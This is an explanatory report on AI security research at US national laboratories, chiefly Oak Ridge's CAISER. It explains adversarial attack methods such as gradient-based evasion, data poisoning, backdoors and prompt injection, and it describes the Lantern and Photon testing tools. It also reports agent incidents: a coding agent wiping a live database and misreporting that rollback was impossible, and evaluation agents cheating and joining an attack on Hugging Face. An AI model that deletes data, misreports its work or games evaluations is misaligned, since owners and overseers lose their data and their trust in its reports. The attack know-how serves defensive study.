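# AI security research at the US national laboratories: Oak Ridge's Center for AI Security Research and comparable work at Livermore, Sandia and Pacific Northwest

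## What is a national laboratory, and what does it mean by AI security?

The US Department of Energy owns 17 national laboratories, large research institutions whose work ranges from particle physics to nuclear weapons. Several of them also study how artificial intelligence (AI) systems fail. Their researchers attack image classifiers and language models to find weaknesses, build defenses, and try to determine when a system can be trusted in settings where a wrong answer could do serious harm. Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL) in Tennessee set up a dedicated Center for AI Security Research (CAISER) in 2023. Lawrence Livermore in California, Sandia in New Mexico and California, and Pacific Northwest in Washington State do comparable work through research groups, projects and testbeds.

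### Government-owned, contractor-run

The laboratories' operating model dates from the Manhattan Project, when the government needed scientists quickly. Many people believed then, as they do now, that federal rules on pay and hiring made it hard to recruit and keep scientists, as Gallo (2026) explains in *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*. The government therefore adopted what the Department of Energy (2024) calls the "government-owned, contractor-operated" site. The government owns the facilities, and a university, nonprofit or company employs the staff and manages the work under a long contract. The contractor earns a fee that averages less than 3.5 percent of annual operating costs, according to the Department of Energy's *Office of Laboratory Policy*, and the department can replace the contractor without breaking up the laboratory. Federal employees run only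 one laboratory, the National Energy Technology Laboratory, according to the laboratory directors' council, NLDC (2021).

The other 16 are federally funded research and development centers, a legal category. Such a center may see sensitive government data and companies' proprietary data that an ordinary contractor would not. In return, it must stay objective and free of conflicts of interest, and it may not use its access to compete with private firms for federal research contracts. It may work for agencies other than its sponsor where the private sector lacks the capability. Contracts last up to five years, but agencies can renew them repeatedly. Gallo's example is Pacific Northwest, which has operated under the same contract since 1964. The arrangement is attractive for AI testing because a laboratory can handle material that its government customer could not give to a software vendor,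 and it has no rival model to sell.

Two parts of the Energy Department oversee the laboratories discussed here. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Energy (DOE) Office of Science* (2024), the Office of Science conducts most of the department's basic research and oversees 10 of its 17 laboratories. Oak Ridge and Pacific Northwest are among those 10. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the nuclear arsenal, oversees Livermore, Sandia and Los Alamos.

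Oak Ridge is known for computing and for the breadth of its research. ORNL's *Turning AI into something we can trust* (2025) describes it as the country's largest multidisciplinary national laboratory, and its Frontier machine was the world's first exascale supercomputer, able to perform a billion billion calculations a second. Livermore designs nuclear weapons. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Lab at a Glance*, it also houses El Capitan, an exascale machine for national security work, and the laser facility that achieved fusion ignition in December 2022, when 2.05 megajoules of laser light produced 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy. Sandia engineers the non-nuclear parts of nuclear weapons. Pacific Northwest, which developed beside the former plutonium works at Hanford, is strong in chemistry, environmental science, the power grid and the detection of nuclear material.

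Some laboratories do much more work for outside agencies than others. The spending figures below come from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Federally financed R&D expenditures at federally funded research and development centers* and cover all kinds of research.

| Laboratory | Overseeing office | Contractor | Federal R&D spending, fiscal 2025 | Share from outside the Energy Department |
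|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge | Office of Science | UT-Battelle | $2.26 billion | 14% |
| Pacific Northwest | Office of Science | Battelle Memorial Institute | $1.60 billion | 23% |
| Livermore | NNSA | Lawrence Livermore National Security | $2.14 billion | 21% |
| Sandia | NNSA | National Technology and Engineering Solutions of Sandia, a Honeywell subsidiary | $4.61 billion | 31% |
| Los Alamos | NNSA | Triad National Security | $4.03 billion | 7% |

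Most of Sandia's outside money comes from the Department of Defense. Work for military and intelligence customers is often classified, and so is much of what the weapons laboratories do for NNSA. Public papers, slides and web pages therefore show only the unclassified part of the laboratories' AI research. Outsiders can't tell how large the classified part is, and a topic's absence from the public record is weak evidence that a laboratory neglects it.

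### Four kinds of failure

An AI system can cause harm because someone attacked it, because someone used it to do harm, because it made an ordinary error, or because it pursued an aim nobody intended. Most of this division comes from *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper that sorts risks by which actor, if any, has bad intent. The paper distinguishes misuse, misalignment and mistakes, along with a looser class of "structural" harms for which no single party is at fault. Covering the laboratories' research requires one more category, for attacks by outsiders on the AI system itself.

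An adversarial attack is a deliberate attempt to make an AI system fail by manipulating its inputs, training data or surroundings. For example, an attacker might alter a stop sign so that a car's vision system classifies it as a speed limit sign.

Misuse means using a working AI system for a harmful purpose, as when a hacker uses a language model to help attack critical infrastructure.

Unreliability involves no bad intent. Shah and colleagues imagine an AI agent that runs a power grid and causes an outage by overloading a transmission line it does not know needs maintenance. An agent here is a language model with tools that let it act, for instance by running commands. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives more everyday examples, such as fabricated information, flawed code and misleading advice. According to the report, current techniques reduce such failures, but not enough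 for many high-stakes settings.

A system is misaligned when it pursues aims its developers or users did not intend, with no attacker involved. Shah and colleagues give the example of a model whose confident answers survive human scrutiny even though it "knows" they are wrong. They acknowledge that they use "knows" very broadly, to include even an "instinctive" bias left over from training. This makes it hard to tell a misaligned act from a mistake from the outside.

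### The vocabulary of attack

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a report for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, compiles the standard terms for the first kind of failure. It separates predictive AI, which assigns labels or scores, from generative AI, which produces text or images. It then classifies each attack by the stage of the system's life when it happens and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

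An evasion attack targets a trained model while it is in use. The attacker makes a small change to an input so that the model gets wrong what it would otherwise have gotten right. The altered stop sign is one example. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a set of Sandia slides (Kegelmeyer, 2023), shows another, a patterned sweater that hides its wearer from software for detecting people.

Data poisoning comes earlier, when the attacker corrupts the training data to change how the model behaves later, for example by switching some labels so that accuracy quietly drops. A backdoor is a subtler version in which the model behaves normally until a chosen trigger appears in its input. In model poisoning, the attacker tampers with the model directly. Kegelmeyer describes a face recognition network whose weights researchers had edited by hand. Its overall accuracy remained 99.35 percent, so a buyer who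 checked only that score would not have noticed that the network identified new photographs of Morgan Freeman as Scarlett Johansson 91.51 percent of the time.

Some attacks steal information instead of causing errors. Membership inference reveals whether a particular record was in the training data, model inversion reconstructs that data, and model extraction copies the model by querying it. The difficulty of an attack depends heavily on what the attacker can see. A white-box attacker knows every internal parameter, while a black-box attacker can only submit inputs and observe the outputs. Red teaming means testing a system by playing the attacker.

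Language models brought further terms. In prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions into the text that a model reads. The injection is indirect when the instructions are in a web page, email or file that the model opens for an innocent user. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse, such as explaining how to make a weapon. A jailbreak is both an attack and a form of misuse, because the person defeats the safeguards in order to misuse the capabilities they protect. Vassilev and colleagues accordingly list prompt injection under "misuse violations" as well as other headings.

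Kegelmeyer's scheme for Sandia goes further, with four main headings: subvert (poisoning), evade, reveal (stealing information) and apply. The last covers misuse, meaning the use of machine learning for hostile purposes such as faking video or discovering toxic chemicals. Neither scheme covers systems that fail without an adversary. Vassilev and colleagues explicitly exclude flaws such as inaccuracy that arise outside adversarial use. They do list "misaligned outputs", but their catalog contains only attacks, so the phrase must refer to something an attacker causes. Anyone searching the security literature for work on misalignment will probably find the term used in this sense.

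### One deletion, four causes

If an agent deletes data it should have kept, the owner sees the same loss whatever the cause, but each of the four kinds of failure would need a different fix.

In July 2025 the founder of SaaStr, a software business community, reported that a coding agent from the company Replit had deleted his live database during a declared freeze on changes. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) recounts that the agent then told him a rollback was impossible, but Replit's rollback restored the data. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt the incident offline to test the reported cause, a database that development work shared with the live site. Agents were asked to fix a bug in a project whose test suite used the live database, so an agent checking its fix in the normal way would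 wipe 1,206 records. In an otherwise identical copy of the project, the tests used a temporary database. Current models wiped the records in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 sessions without it. The experiment cannot establish what happened inside the original agent, but it shows that a badly arranged workspace is enough to cause the loss, which makes ordinary unreliability the natural explanation.

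An attack nearly produced the same result in the same month. 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent* reported that a hacker added an instruction to Amazon's coding assistant Q telling it to "delete file-system and cloud resources", and that Amazon shipped the altered version to its users. Amazon's cloud division, AWS (2025), found that a syntax error had stopped the code from running. Kaya and colleagues observed both attack and error in one experiment. They gave small open models routine database chores and hid a malicious instruction in one customer support note. When they restricted the agents' permissions, between a third and a little over half of the original records lost on four of the database systems were deleted in line with that instruction. The rest were lost without any such instruction.

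In misuse, an AI agent does exactly what its user asks. For example, a dismissed employee whose login still works might order the company's agent to empty a shared drive.

A misaligned agent that has learned to protect its score might delete a log to hide that it cheated on a task. This example is hypothetical, but agents have already gone well beyond their instructions in pursuit of a score. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI, agents given an impossible task looked for a way to cheat. Wang and colleagues report that about 1,200 of them came to share an improvised message board, and that 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, with no human attacker directing them.

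Classifying a real incident into one of these categories requires records that the victim may not have. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) directs investigators to the tools an agent could use, its written reasoning, and the surrounding software, which may, for instance, have failed to show the agent an error message. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) attributes the failure to the whole system, because a model's behavior does damage only when combined with the credentials and authority that people gave it.

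Public reports suggest that attacks have caused a small share of the damage so far. Wang and colleagues' catalog includes 72 agent incidents that caused real-world harm, of which 62 had no attacker and only 2 were prompt injections. By contrast, of 89 attacks that researchers had demonstrated on commercial products, 76 were prompt injections. AI models assigned these labels, but when another model relabeled the 72 incidents without seeing the original labels, its labels matched the originals in 66 cases on whether there was an attacker. The larger limitation is that the catalog consists of public reports, many of them about coding tools. It therefore provides little evidence about what a hostile state might attempt against a military or intelligence system, and the possibility of such attacks is a large part of why national laboratories study them.

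### Security, safety, assurance and trust

Some academic writers distinguish safety from security by intent. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) assigns unintentional failures to safety and deliberate hostile acts to security, and criticizes technical and policy communities for using the words interchangeably. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of the field, adopts the same definitions and places both accidents and misalignment under safety. Misuse is hard to classify this way because a person intends harm but the AI system may be working correctly.

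The weapons laboratories have long made a similar distinction for nuclear weapons. Livermore describes its mission as ensuring the "safety, security, and reliability" of the nuclear deterrent. A weapon is safe if it will not go off by accident, secure if no unauthorized person can use it, and reliable if it works on command.

Oak Ridge's terms vary more in its writing about AI. CAISER's own account, ORNL's *Securing the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, is fairly strict. It describes a center that hardens AI systems "against adversarial threats" and examines hardware, data supply chains and human procedures as well as the model. The laboratory's wider AI Initiative is less consistent. One ORNL page promises AI that is "secure, trustworthy, and energy efficient", and extends security to threats that come from AI systems, including misinformation. An ORNL article by the laboratory's director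 of AI programs gives the three pillars as "safety, trustworthiness and energy-efficiency". ORNL slides from 2023 list "alignment" under the heading "secure", but this is thin evidence of research on misalignment, because the same slides also mention "goal alignment" among routine checks on whether developers have built the right product.

Amir Sadovnik, CAISER's research lead, begins the abstract of his lecture *What do we mean when we talk about AI Safety and Security?* (Sadovnik, 2025) with a consultancy's warning to the State Department about risks up to human extinction. He then asks whether people who use the terms "AI safety" and "AI security" are clear about what they mean. On another occasion, covered in GovCIO Media's *Energy Lab Officials Highlight Importance of AI Security*, he spoke of learning about security across fields to reach "the goals of making AI safe", which treats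 security as one of the means to safety.

Assurance is the gathering of evidence that a system will perform as required in a stated use. The term is common in defense work. When Oak Ridge and Vanderbilt University announced a partnership on military AI in 2024, they promised "science-based AI assurance methods" (reprinted in FORNL 2024). The Oak Ridge slides divide assurance into verification, which checks whether engineers built the product correctly, and validation, which checks whether they built the right product. Assurance covers both accidents and attacks. For example, a drone that has to recognize vehicles must cope with fog and with misleading patterns that an enemy paints on the roofs.

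"Trustworthy" is the broadest of these words. Vassilev and colleagues treat secure, robust and resilient operation as elements of trustworthy AI. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy", which ORNL repeated when it announced its support for the order. A laboratory project on trustworthy AI may therefore concern hostile inputs, inaccuracy or both, and the only way to tell is to check its methods and test data.

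## How did Oak Ridge's center begin, and what is it set up to do?

Oak Ridge had studied AI for more than four decades before it opened a center for AI security. In 1979, according to the laboratory's magazine, its mathematicians and scientists started the Oak Ridge Applied Artificial Intelligence Project to evaluate what AI could do for research. From 2012 the laboratory built its leading supercomputers around graphics processors, the chips that drove AI's growth in the same decade. The laboratory founded its AI Initiative in 2019, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Tourassi named associate laboratory director for Computing and Computational Sciences*.

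The laboratory's cybersecurity researchers worked in the Cyber Resilience and Intelligence Division, which was in a different directorate from the supercomputers. Oak Ridge National Laboratory (2023) described their concern as hostile states that exploit weak points in national infrastructure. One research section looked for vulnerabilities in software, hardware and complex systems, and another developed ways to identify adversaries while protecting citizens' privacy.

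### From veterans' records to AI security

Edmon Begoli, CAISER's founding director, traces the center to a medical project. In April 2024, he and Amir Sadovnik, the research lead, took reporters' questions at a session of the Defense Writers Group (2024). Begoli said Oak Ridge holds health records for the Department of Veterans Affairs covering, he believed, 24 million people. From about 2016, his team used the records to build models that could help prevent suicide and improve the understanding of cancer and heart disease.

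The team wanted to know whether it could safely give a finished model to others. It could not, because a recipient might invert the model and recover patients' data. The team also worried about models trained at other institutions, which medical researchers routinely downloaded and applied to their own patients. A model with a good accuracy score could still have been poisoned. The team's duty was to protect the veterans, so it did not pursue the research then.

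This is a founder's recollection from several years later, but it is consistent with his career. He led the design of the Energy Department's first platforms for computing on protected data, according to his Oak Ridge National Laboratory profile, *Edmon Begoli*. CAISER's secure laboratories are also in the same place as the veterans' records.

Begoli dates the center's formation to the beginning of 2023. That June, Oak Ridge organized a workshop on adversarial AI threats with the Science and Technology Directorate of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and the Homeland Security Systems Engineering and Development Institute, a research center that works for DHS. More than 80 experts attended, including some from the European Union and Japan, according to Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Workshops Convene on Complex Homeland Security Challenges* (2023). Pacific Northwest sent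 four people. Its director of homeland security programs, Ryan Eddy, called the meeting a "helpful first step" and saw room for cooperation on standards and building secure systems.

Oak Ridge announced CAISER in late September 2023 (Ballard, *ORNL launches new Center for AI Security Research*, September 27, 2023), about a month before President Biden's executive order on AI gave the Energy Department a part in testing AI systems. Begoli told reporters that the timing was fortunate and that work on the center had begun before work on the order. He said that CAISER mainly supported other agencies under the order with experiments and red teaming.

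### The founding mandate

Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *ORNL launches Center for AI Security Research* lists four tasks for the center (CAISER). CAISER would research AI's vulnerabilities and AI-related threats to national security. It would develop ways to test AI products for robustness. It would write strategic reports and scientific studies with partners in industry and national security. It would also educate the public, policymakers and security officials.

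The statement named the DHS Science and Technology Directorate and the Air Force Research Laboratory's Information Directorate as examples of federal partners. Senior officials from both endorsed the center. Dimitri Kusnezov, the DHS under secretary for science and technology, expected it to play "a critical role" in helping his department understand AI threats.

CAISER began with cybersecurity, biometrics, geospatial intelligence and nuclear nonproliferation, four fields in which Oak Ridge already had expertise. In each, an agency might rely on software to distinguish dangerous things from harmless ones, and an adversary would have a reason to fool that software.

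Begoli gave reporters the example of an attacker who inserts a phrase into a collection of clean PDF files. A malware detector trained on that collection learns to associate the phrase with harmless files. The attacker then puts the same phrase in an infected PDF, and the detector lets it through. Developers often build one model by refining another, sometimes through six or seven rounds, so a flaw planted in a harmless civilian model could end up in a military network's defenses.

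Biometric systems identify people by features such as their faces. ORNL reports that Begoli's colleagues altered a photograph of him so that it still looked like him to people, but a biometric system identified it as someone else. Geospatial intelligence relies on software that interprets satellite and other imagery, and Sadovnik told reporters that adding a patch can make a vision system mistake a tank for a school bus. In nonproliferation, the center evaluates AI used in international monitoring and detection.

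At the launch, Begoli spoke of "defining a new field", and at a Defense Writers Group session in 2024 he told reporters that nobody was looking at these problems systematically. But in the same session he dated the first published exploits to 2014 and put the number of papers on adversarial AI at 340,000. His claim makes more sense if the field lacked verification. He complained that some published attacks only half work, because the researchers needed a dissertation rather than a usable exploit. CAISER's researchers therefore try to reproduce an attack before they use it to test a model. Begoli prefers to call this "AI vulnerability research", and uses "red teaming" mainly because outsiders know the term.

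He placed the center between companies, which concentrate on their own products, and universities, which pay less attention to applications. He praised the AI company Anthropic, whose staff had met with his, but argued that it focused narrowly on risks to its profits. He gave no example, and it would be hard to show that a company's commercial interests differ from the public's on a given risk. Oak Ridge has commercial pressures of its own, since it depends on agencies to commission work, and their needs influence which risks it studies.

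### People and organization

Begoli's profile still lists him as director. Sadovnik, one of the founders, runs several research projects and handles partnerships, workshops and teaching, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Dr. Amir Sadovnik*. He was previously an assistant professor at the University of Tennessee and at Lafayette College.

ORNL has not published a staff count, a membership list or a budget for CAISER. Members of the center presented to 40 researchers and guests at a one-day summit after the launch, according to ORNL's *AI researchers are challenging the science behind securing AI systems*. The talks covered face recognition, ways to influence a language model without access to its workings, and "polyglot" files, which combine two file types in one and can help an attacker get into a system.

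CAISER's researchers probably hold their jobs in ordinary Oak Ridge groups. When CAISER opened, Begoli was also head of the Advanced Intelligent Systems Section. That section gained a Secure AI Research group in 2026, and Oak Ridge National Laboratory advertised for its leader that May in *Group Leader, Secure AI Research* (2026). The group will study jailbreaks, prompt injection, data poisoning and agents that use tools insecurely. These topics largely overlap with CAISER's, though the notice does not mention the center. The group's leader will hire staff, manage a budget and seek work from defense, intelligence and homeland security agencies.

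Four months earlier, Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Managing Director for CAISER* (2026) had advertised a different kind of job. Candidates needed at least seven years in business development, partnerships or program management and a record of securing funding, but did not need a doctorate. The director's main task would be to find federal and industrial partners. ORNL does not appear to have announced an appointment.

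The two notices suggest that research groups employ many of the scientists, while CAISER gives their work a common name and agenda and a way to reach customers. The division may be less neat in practice, since another vacancy notice, Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *AI Security Systems Architect*, places the job within CAISER itself. The architect will build systems in which AI models attack one another to expose weaknesses. Both this job and the managing director's require a clearance for nuclear secrets and access to sensitive intelligence, so some of the center's work is probably classified.

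Begoli told GovCIO Media that competition for AI specialists is severe and that Oak Ridge keeps people by offering work they often cannot do elsewhere.

He and Sadovnik also wanted to involve more disciplines. In 2024 they argued that computer scientists alone could not judge how deepfakes affect elderly people or countries with less experience of digital media, and that the field needed psychologists, philosophers, lawyers and social scientists. Sadovnik admitted that the center had not done enough on such questions. There is little sign that it has since recruited from those disciplines. ORNL now describes the center's researchers as experts in machine learning, mathematics and natural language processing, and the technical vacancies call for degrees in computing and related fields.

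### The partnership with Vanderbilt

CAISER plans to work with Vanderbilt University on AI assurance. Vanderbilt University's *Tennessee institutions partner to develop dependable AI for national security applications* (2024) reports that the university and the laboratory announced the partnership at a regional summit in Nashville on May 29, 2024. According to *ISIS partners with ORNL to develop science-based AI assurance methods*, the university's Institute for Software Integrated Systems handles its share of the work. The institute studies "learning-enabled cyber-physical systems", which are machines, such as aircraft, whose control software includes a trained model. Oak Ridge contributes its computers and its experience in attacking and hardening models.

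The partners chose military autonomous vehicles as their first subject, particularly the X-62A VISTA, an F-16 fighter that AI can fly. Earlier that month the secretary of the Air Force, Frank Kendall, had ridden in it for about an hour while it performed combat maneuvers without human intervention. According to FORNL, the partners aim to supply evidence that lets such systems meet the Defense Department's requirements for "Continuous Authorization to Operate", a security approval that depends on constant monitoring instead of an occasional review. Constant monitoring suits software that learns, because retraining a model can change its behavior in ways that an earlier test would not have covered.

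The partners also promised to give decision-makers the confidence to adopt AI rapidly. This goal is in tension with testing, because a useful test must be able to show that an aircraft is not ready. In the announcement, they did not say what would happen in that case or give a budget or schedule.

### How the center's description has changed

ORNL now describes CAISER's work under four headings: end-to-end security assessments, testing on supercomputers, vulnerability research, and small AI models for remote devices. The center's list of fields has changed too. The table compares the founding statement with the center's current web page and with the job notice for a managing director.

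| Field | Founding statement, 2023 | Current web page | Job notice, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Geospatial intelligence | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear nonproliferation | Yes | Yes | No |
| Biometrics | Yes | Only as a type of system whose vulnerabilities it studies | No |
| Autonomous systems | No | Yes | Yes |
| Small models for remote devices | No | Yes | Yes |

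The job notice doesn't mention nonproliferation, but this probably means little because the notice is short. Both recent descriptions show the move from biometrics toward autonomous systems. CAISER now works with Oak Ridge's Autonomous Systems Lab on drones, vehicles and robots. ORNL has not explained the change, but it fits the Air Force's interest in autonomous vehicles. The Air Force laboratory and DHS were still named as partners in January 2026.

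The small models, known as TinyML, can run on a microcontroller, a simple chip found in household appliances. GovCIO Media & Research's *Inside Oak Ridge National Lab's Pioneer Approach to AI* lists surveillance drones and long-lived sensor networks as uses. ORNL wants these models to withstand attack, but much of their appeal is that they need little energy, so the center's work on them extends somewhat beyond security.

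Supercomputing has become much more prominent. The founding statement did not mention it among CAISER's tasks, but testing on Frontier is now one of the four headings. In March 2026, the center introduced Photon, a tool that uses Frontier to run many attacks on AI models at once (Jamison, 2026, *ORNL Develops Photon Framework to Detect AI Vulnerabilities at Scale*).

Strategic reports and public education, two of the four founding tasks, no longer have their own headings, but outreach has continued. Sadovnik lectured at Purdue University in March 2025 and demonstrated the center's tools at a Washington exhibition that June, where he found much interest in using AI for national security but less in securing the models, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *ORNL showcases latest innovations at AI+ Expo*.

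In 2024 Begoli told reporters that the center's mission included working out whether AI could really threaten humanity's existence, although Sadovnik added that this was not its main focus. This was the broadest of the center's early aims, and it is harder to find in the current description, which is about adversarial threats.

ORNL calls CAISER "the nation's premier research center" for AI risks and promises insights that "no other center can match". It offers no comparison with other institutions to support these claims. Begoli was more modest in 2024, when he told reporters he was not claiming that only CAISER wanted to work on these problems. ORNL's Frontier supercomputer is an asset, but Livermore has an exascale machine too. The claim about end-to-end assessments is harder to judge, because ORNL does not appear to have published a list of the systems CAISER has assessed.

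## How does Oak Ridge search AI models for weaknesses?

CAISER has named two tools of its own for finding weaknesses in AI models. With Lantern, a person designs an attack on a single image by hand. Photon runs many attacks at a time automatically on the Frontier supercomputer. Young, Brogan and colleagues (2025) describe Lantern in enough detail for an outsider to understand how it works. ORNL has announced speed figures for Photon but does not appear to have published a technical paper on it.

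### How an evasion attack works

Lantern produces evasion attacks. A computer stores an image as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each color at each pixel. A classifier turns those numbers into a score for each possible label and picks the label with the highest score. Developers train it with a measure called the loss, L, which is large when the correct label gets a low score. They calculate how a small change to each of the model's weights would affect the loss, adjust the weights to reduce it, and repeat.

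An attacker can make a similar calculation but leave the weights alone and change the image so that the loss rises. The gradient, ∇L, lists how fast the loss rises as each number in the image increases. The fast gradient sign method uses it to take a single step:

x' = x + ε·sign(∇L)

Here x is the original image and x' is the altered one. The sign function keeps only the plus or minus of each entry in the gradient. The attacker adds ε to every pixel value where an increase would raise the loss and subtracts ε where a decrease would. No pixel value changes by more than ε, so people will hardly notice the change if ε is small.

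A linear classifier shows why such small changes can do so much. Suppose that a classifier calculates a score s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b and labels the image "tank" if s is above zero. To lower the score, the attacker subtracts ε from each number with a positive weight and adds ε to each number with a negative weight. Each change lowers the score by ε times the size of the weight, so the total drop is

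ε·(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

No other change within the limit can lower the score further, because changing any single number can lower it by at most ε|wᵢ|. With weights of 2, −1 and 0.5 and an ε of 0.1, the drop is 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.35. An image that scored 0.3 now scores −0.05 and loses its label.

Real images have far more than three numbers. Many classifiers take images of 224 by 224 pixels in three colors, or 150,528 numbers. If every weight has a size of 0.01, and ε is 0.01 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness), the attack lowers the score by about 15. Random noise that raises or lowers each number by the same 0.01 would typically shift the score by about 0.04, because most of the changes would cancel out. A model can therefore classify grainy photographs correctly and still fail under attack.

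One step is enough for a linear classifier because its gradient is the same everywhere. In a deep network, the gradient changes as the image changes, and a single large step may go wrong. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient each time:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α·sign(∇L(xₜ)))

The step size α is smaller than ε. After each step, the projection Π takes any number that has moved more than ε from its original value and puts it back at the limit. With an α of 0.002 and an ε of 0.01, a number can reach its limit in five steps, and later steps can still move it back. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a particular wrong label, calculates the loss for that label, and subtracts the gradient instead of adding it, which moves the image toward the label.

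Both methods need the gradient, so they require access to the model's internals or a good substitute. Outside testers often have neither. Engineers at SwRI, a nonprofit research institute in Texas, generated images that stopped a vehicle from recognizing a pedestrian. They note that companies often do not disclose how such vision systems work, which makes independent testing harder. Testers can still use black-box attacks, which use the model's outputs to estimate how to change the input, but these usually take many more queries.

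Young and colleagues date the discovery of this weakness in deep networks to 2013, and Begoli dates the first published exploits to 2014. Researchers had already been attacking simpler machine learning systems for years. Tekeste (2026) calls the 2014 starting date a "widespread misconception" in *AML*, a survey of 20 years of the field.

### Lantern and the attacker who needs one image

Researchers usually evaluate an attack by running it on a large set of images and reporting its success rate, the percentage of altered images that the model gets wrong. Young and colleagues argue that this does not resemble a real attack. Someone trying to hide from a face recognition system may have only one photograph to alter, and would try several attacks and settings, then keep the result that fooled the system with the least visible change. An attacker does not need the statistically significant results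 over many images that academic journals look for.

Suppose each combination of settings fools a model on 10 percent of images, and an attacker tries 20 combinations on one image. If the attempts were independent, the chance that at least one would work is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent. The real chance would be lower, because an image that resists one combination probably resists similar ones, but the 10 percent success rate could still badly understate the danger.

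This argument depends on the attacker being able to check each attempt, either on the target or on a copy of it. Someone who gets only one try at an unfamiliar system has a chance of success closer to the average. Success rates can also show things that a single attack cannot, such as whether a new defense works better than an old one. An engineer who sees a model fail on one picture doesn't know whether it would fail on one in ten or nine in ten. Young and colleagues suggest connecting Lantern to Armory, another testing tool, to give users more quantitative results.

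A Lantern user chooses a model, uploads an image, selects an attack and adjusts its settings. Lantern displays the original image, the altered image and the difference between them. If the change is too obvious or the attack fails, the user adjusts the settings and runs the attack again.

The user can also draw a mask, which confines the changes to one part of the image. In the linear example, only the weights inside the mask would affect the score, so a mask over 5 percent of the image would reduce the largest possible drop from about 15 to 0.75. To recover the full effect, the attacker would have to raise ε from 0.01 to 0.2, which people would notice. An attacker in the physical world may accept a noticeable change because it is easier to put a sticker on a vehicle than to make a faint change to everything a camera sees.

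Young and colleagues demonstrate the mask on a photograph of a minivan. The attacker restricts the change to the bumper area and runs a targeted PGD attack to make the model label the minivan a sports car. The article says the attack succeeded because the model classified the altered image "as a minivan", but that is the correct label, and the article almost certainly meant "sports car". The example is purely digital. A pattern on a real bumper would have to work from different angles and in different light.

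Their second example is an attack on ArcFace, a face recognition model that turns each face into a list of numbers and treats two photographs as the same person if their lists are close together. Because the model doesn't output a label, the attacker replaces the usual loss with the distance between the two lists and tries to increase it. Young and colleagues first ran a standard PGD attack with different values of ε. Above 0.1, the altered photograph was noisy enough to look suspicious.

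They then changed other settings, including how the attack measures distance. The original attack used L2 distance, which squares the differences before adding them and so gives large differences extra weight. The new one used L1 distance, which adds the sizes of the differences without squaring them. Young and colleagues conclude that quick adjustments can turn an obvious, ineffective attack into a subtle and highly effective one. The article's text includes no match scores to support this, and it does not specify whether the distance is between the two pictures or between ArcFace's representations of the two faces.

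Most of Lantern's attacks come from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), an open-source library started at IBM and partly funded by DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency. ART has more than 30 evasion attacks and works with models from all the main machine learning frameworks. Lantern adds a web interface, which it builds partly from the attacks' own code. It reads an attack's default settings, infers the type of value each one takes, and creates a suitable control. A developer can add the mask to a compatible ART attack by combining two existing pieces of code. This saves time in a field where, according to Young and colleagues, new attacks appear almost daily.

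Young and colleagues built the Lantern workbench, with money from Oak Ridge's internal research fund, because they saw a lack of tools that let nonexperts design one-off attacks. *Panda or not Panda?* (You, Tse and Zhao, 2023) had already presented an interactive tool for understanding attacks on image classifiers, so Lantern's main contribution is probably its combination of masks, adjustable attacks and a simple way to add one's own model. Young and colleagues show that Lantern can produce attacks, but not how much faster or better people work with it. They do not report a trial with users or a weakness in any deployed system.

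### From tuning networks to attacking them

Designing attacks by hand is too slow for some agencies that CAISER serves. In GovCIO Media & Research's *DOE Accelerates AI Research to Defend Critical Infrastructure*, Begoli said that people need "months and months" to assess a model, while an agency might have to deploy it within a month. CAISER was then preparing to release Photon to speed up these assessments.

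Photon is adapted from DeepHyper, software for tuning a neural network's hyperparameters. These are settings that a developer chooses before training, such as the number of layers and the size of each training step. Balaji, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *Network Architecture Search of X-ray Based Scientific Applications*, used DeepHyper to redesign a network that locates bright spots in X-ray images of materials. The new network was about 31 percent more accurate than the original and about 88 percent smaller.

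DeepHyper repeatedly picks a promising combination of settings, trains a network with them, records how well the network performs, and uses the result to choose the next combination. ORNL's *Photon framework scales AI vulnerability discovery* explains that CAISER's researchers adapted this search in Photon to find the settings that make an attack most effective against a given model. Photon begins with attacks from the published literature and refines those that work while continuing to look for other weaknesses. The cycle ends when the model's performance stops getting worse. ORNL has not listed the settings that Photon adjusts.

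Each test takes time, because it involves training a network or, in Photon's case, querying the target model. DeepHyper therefore maintains a much cheaper surrogate model that predicts how well an untested combination will perform. As Egele, Balaprakash and colleagues (2025), in *DeepHyper*, explain, the surrogate is a type of random forest, a collection of decision trees that each make a prediction. The average of their predictions is μ, and their disagreement provides a measure of uncertainty, σ. Decision trees can handle choices between categories as well as numbers, which suits a search that may have to choose between different kinds of attack. DeepHyper gives each candidate x the score

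UCB(x) = μ(x) + κ·σ(x)

and tests the candidate with the highest score. UCB stands for "upper confidence bound", and κ determines how much uncertainty counts in a candidate's favor.

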